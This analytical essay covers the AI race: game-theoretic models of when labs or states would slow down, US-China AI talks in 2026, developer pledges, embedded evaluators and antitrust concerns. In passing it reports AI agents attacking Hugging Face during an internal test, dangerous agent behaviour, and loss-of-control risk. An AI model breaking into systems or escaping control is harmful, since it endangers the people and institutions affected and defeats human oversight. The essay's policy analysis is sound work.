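| Second state's share | Value of AGI above which being first is better | Value above which deploying brings an expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 30% | 31 | 196 |
| 45% | 125 | 250 |
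| 47.6% | 262.5 | 262.5 |

Sharing gives both states less reason to hurry. If AGI is worth 100, a state that would get 45 by coming second prefers to let its rival go first. But sharing also reduces the winner's gain, so the suicide region moves upward and disappears only when the shares are nearly equal. Such shares might come from a treaty or from technology spreading quickly. Tan also considers making a state forfeit money if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate, but the sum needed to eliminate the region would be twice each state's loss from a disaster. He accepts that nobody could pay this for an existential disaster and suggests the method mainly for smaller ones.

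The model also predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it changed the rewards for winning. Events in 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Dangerous behaviour by AI agents led OpenAI to pause training only briefly, but a powerful new AI model helped bring the American and Chinese governments back to talks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and steered the talks to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals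 to limit a technology as a trap. Even so, both governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a regular dialogue, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency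 Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the most likely reasons for one government to warn the other were AI agents breaking into computer systems or accidentally causing serious harm, for example by shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

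A channel like this could prevent a war that began with a misunderstanding. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But a state that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so an explanation would help more if it came with evidence. The channel would not address the commitment problem, because even two states that understand each other perfectly may fight if one expects to become much weaker.

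Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Trump promised "joint guardrails" without giving details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

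Human control could stop a faulty AI system from starting a war by itself. It would help less if commanders under pressure approved whatever the system recommended, a danger that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described to VOA. It also would not stop leaders from deliberately attacking a rival before AI made that rival stronger.

The two governments continued to compete while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from advanced chips abroad, and China objected. Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips. If Chinese officials believe this too, the restrictions may increase their fear of the kind of shift in power that Powell described. According to KJZZ, Trump said he would accept selling China no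 chips at all, but warned that China would then make its own. He and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

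## Whether competitors can slow down together

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to develop it more slowly. American developers have gone a little further. In September 2026 the heads of several said the industry should slow down, and a few companies paused some of their own work for days or weeks. A longer slowdown would need rivals to take part, and each would have to believe that the others were keeping to the agreement.

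### What makes cooperation easier

Companies can cooperate on safety while they compete on everything else, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps its precautions above some acceptable level, and defects if it lets them slip to save time. A company has more reason to cooperate when:

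- it is more confident that its rivals will cooperate
- it gains more if everyone cooperates
- it loses less if it cooperates and a rival doesn't
- it gains less by taking advantage of a rival's caution
- it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

The two founders show how these factors work together. In the version where a founder who races alone brings a 35 percent risk of disaster, holding back gives her a payoff of 63 if her rival also holds back and 33.8 if he races. Racing gives her 57.2 if he holds back and 42 if he races too. Holding back is therefore better only if she thinks the chance that he will do the same is above about 59 percent. If a regulator fined anyone who raced alone, and the fine reduced her payoff by 5, that threshold would fall to 43 percent. If she could instead insure herself against being left behind, raising her payoff in that case from 33.8 to 38, the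 threshold would be 41 percent. Either measure would let her cooperate with a rival she trusts less, though neither would make him more honest.

Other industries have cooperated on safety with mixed success. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it inspects their plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear institute may have the better reputation because a government regulator monitors its work and can impose real penalties.

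AI developers compete with each other repeatedly, which should help them cooperate, because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to stop cooperating too. This deterrent weakens if AI improves so fast that one company can win before the others respond. It also depends on the others recognizing a violation, and "responsible development" is vague enough that two honest companies could disagree about whether one of them had broken the agreement.

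### How two rivals could restrain each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which includes research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

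No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them caused it.

In this model, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A firm paces when it develops AI more slowly than it could so that safety can keep up. If both firms pace, their capabilities stay exactly level with safety.

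As an invented example, suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), and firms discount future profit by 15 percent a year. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20), or 5 percent a year, with no risk. A stream of profit that starts at 1 is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, profit grows by 10 percent a year, but a disaster may end it. With a constant hazard of λ whenever a firm is above the safety level, the stream is worth 1/(0.15 + λ − 0.10). That is 12.5 if the hazard is 3 percent a year, 10 if it is 5 percent, and about 6.7 if it is 10 percent. Both firms therefore do better by pacing together when the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

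They may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 5 and 15 percent in this example:

| Hazard per year | What two level firms can keep up |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% | Pacing, because racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle range, a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. Pacing can also last if each firm paces until it sees the other speed up and then races forever, because the threat of a permanent race deters both from speeding up.

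The upper cutoff comes from a leader's choice when its rival never slows down. By dropping from full speed to the pace of safety, the leader gives up profit growth of 15 percent a year (0.5 × 0.30). If the hazard it avoids is larger than that, it gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival uses the time to catch up. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so expectations matter most in industries where one firm's progress takes a lot of business from the other.

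Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2 percent, because the firms would give up less growth to stay level with safety.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough, or they could end up racing even if both want to pace. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent and both are already past the safety level. They can pause until safety catches up, but their profits stop growing and the danger continues while they wait. By the paper's formulas, they would prefer to race if the pause had to last more than about 3.2 years.

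### Why hidden capabilities undermine restraint

In the version described so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Real developers work on AI models for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed delay.

A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the delay. If developing safely means moving at half of full speed and the delay is a year, the firm gets ahead by six months of full-speed progress. Its rival then starts racing too, but too late to remove the lead, and the firm that cheated earns more until a disaster happens.

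How much this matters depends on the hazard. In the same example, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | About 6 months |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |

Above 15 percent, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. This differs from the finding that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk when developers choose their precautions only once. A firm that can respond over time needs that information to make its threat work.

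The model probably understates the problem, because it treats a hidden AI system as harmless until its release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal test. A developer that cheats can also use an unreleased system to speed up its own research and build its lead faster.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing themselves to reveal internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In their model, the firms agree on how large the hazard is. If instead one developer thinks it is 3 percent a year and the other thinks it is 10 percent, the first has no reason to slow down, and better monitoring won't change that.

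### What a binding limit might achieve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing labs during a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

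Slowing down gives safety research more time, but each lab compares that benefit with what delay costs it alone. In the main scenario, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5). The sum is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would not change which was ahead, so together they would accept a month of delay for only 0.25 percent.

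| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab follows the common rule alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |

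The last row shows the case against acting alone. One lab's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 points, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. By the paper's formulas, that lab's own chance of winning the market would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A lab that cared about more than its own stake might still accept that loss, because the reduction in risk would be enormous for the rest of the world.

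These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ that makes the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't show that competition explains the speed of real developers. When he lowers the racing risk to 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest for the market explains less of the difference. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

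More safety spending has a limited effect on risk without a speed limit. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4.1 percent.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary pacing mainly because they make different assumptions about what firms can do. In Gan's model, labs choose one share of computing power for the whole takeoff and can't punish a rival that cheats, so a voluntary limit is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so they can maintain a limit without outside enforcement if the danger is large and visible enough. Frontier developers can also respond to each other, but a takeoff of 18 months would give them few chances to do so.

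### When a state might prefer to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a similar choice for states, examining when two of them would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure taken from surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, but more slowly. This pause is therefore less strict than the prohibition some of the paper's authors campaign for.

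The result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. The paper measures this harm in multiples of the value of a safe win. When the technology is fairly predictable and two evenly matched states see a rival's victory as worth nothing, the paper's formulas have both racing if the harm is below about 1.6, and each pausing whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

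When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. The leader has little reason to risk hurrying because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake.

A government that expected a loss of control to mean human extinction would presumably put the cost far above 8.9. Neither the United States nor China has stopped, so their leaders may think the cost or the probability is lower, or that superintelligence is far away. The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried, but its evidence comes mostly from 2023 to 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked one of its examples, President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also doesn't explain how either state would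 check that the other had stopped.

### What developers have promised

Real attempts at cooperation have mostly left out a limit on speed and a way to detect cheating, the two things that matter most in these models.

| | Whom it binds | Limit on speed | How outsiders would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI would stop competing with a suitable rival close to AGI | They might not, because OpenAI judges whether a rival is suitable |
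| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody | None | There is nothing to breach |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | None | The evaluators could report it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Auditors could find it, but need not publish it |

OpenAI's charter made the boldest promise. As quoted by Askell and colleagues, it said OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A leading developer that believed this promise could slow down for safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI could avoid keeping the promise by deciding that the leader was careless or not close enough to AGI, and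 it would have more to lose by keeping the promise as its own prospects improved.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The statement committed no company to anything, but it showed executives that a slowdown would have support among employees they fear losing.

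Amodei took up the phrase in September. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei proposed three steps, and committed Anthropic to only one of them:

- Frontier developers give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, for as long as they operate. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
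- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which Amodei compared to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they could tell rivals, or at least a regulator, what they found. This step does not by itself slow anyone down. Amodei also said that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, rather than halting training.

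Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but it would also widen the gap between what developers have and what their rivals can see, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

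On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties, no terms about speed and no requirement to publish the audits. In his model, it therefore does not change each lab's reason to race, though the audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work.

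### What has followed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Unlike the accord, such a law would bind every American frontier developer and cover the speed of development. It is still only a proposal, but he said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

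In the November essay, Amodei also responds to the complaint that Anthropic never explained why other developers would copy its precautions. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that researchers care about and that require little sacrifice from the company. It seems less likely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model, and Amodei is not a neutral source on how well it has worked. He admits that the approach works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

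### Whether pacing would create a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit competition for their own profit. Start-ups and freely downloadable models might not survive the rules. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

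Some of this criticism is strong. A firm that earns $200 million a year from the company it inspects has an incentive not to upset that company, just as accountants have with the companies they audit. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers. Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, but a requirement alone would not determine who chooses them.

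Critics could also draw an argument from Gan's model, though he does not present it that way. His common rule sets the speed that maximises the three labs' combined payoff, as a cartel would. It leaves out both what customers lose when better AI arrives later and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Including both might make the speed higher or lower, depending on how large the danger is, and the labs would be poor judges of that.

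Whether pacing protects the leaders also depends on its form. A limit on how capable models may be would help companies that are behind, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader does wait for its rivals to catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would instead keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic and OpenAI near the top. Lawmakers could also exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier, which would address much of the complaint about start-ups.

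Open publication might replace a speed limit. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real companies would be tempted to keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The result is still a reason to doubt that openness and caution are always opposed.

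Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, but he wants public regulation to change the incentives. He notes that while Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down, it was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The timing is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

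### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look like an agreement of that kind. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Judges also have reason to be suspicious of agreements about the pace of research, because in 1969 the government accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The companies settled.

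Askell and colleagues point out that competition does not always serve the public. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so the law should protect it. When companies compete by polluting or skipping safety tests, the public loses. An agreement that set minimum tests without restricting prices or products would therefore be easier to defend than a joint limit on research. Gan writes that some joint research and standard-setting are already judged case by case under government guidance, but that the regular meetings under the White House Accord may still raise antitrust concerns.

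Amodei calls some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A law limiting how fast companies develop AI would solve most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Courts could also punish a company that broke the limit, which no voluntary promise has made possible so far.

### Whether China would take part

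An American law would not bind China. According to Alberto, Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the institute supported this argument by citing the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

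Amodei replies that the United States should protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips while seeking an agreement on safety, but the restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, Xi called the plan a "Cold War playbook". His objection is understandable, because China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept China behind.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Amodei's terms differ from the ones that sustain pacing in their model, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up and the two then advance together. China would have more reason to accept the model's terms than Amodei's. American officials would have to believe that China was the kind of rival they could safely let catch up, and that they would notice in time if it kept racing afterwards.
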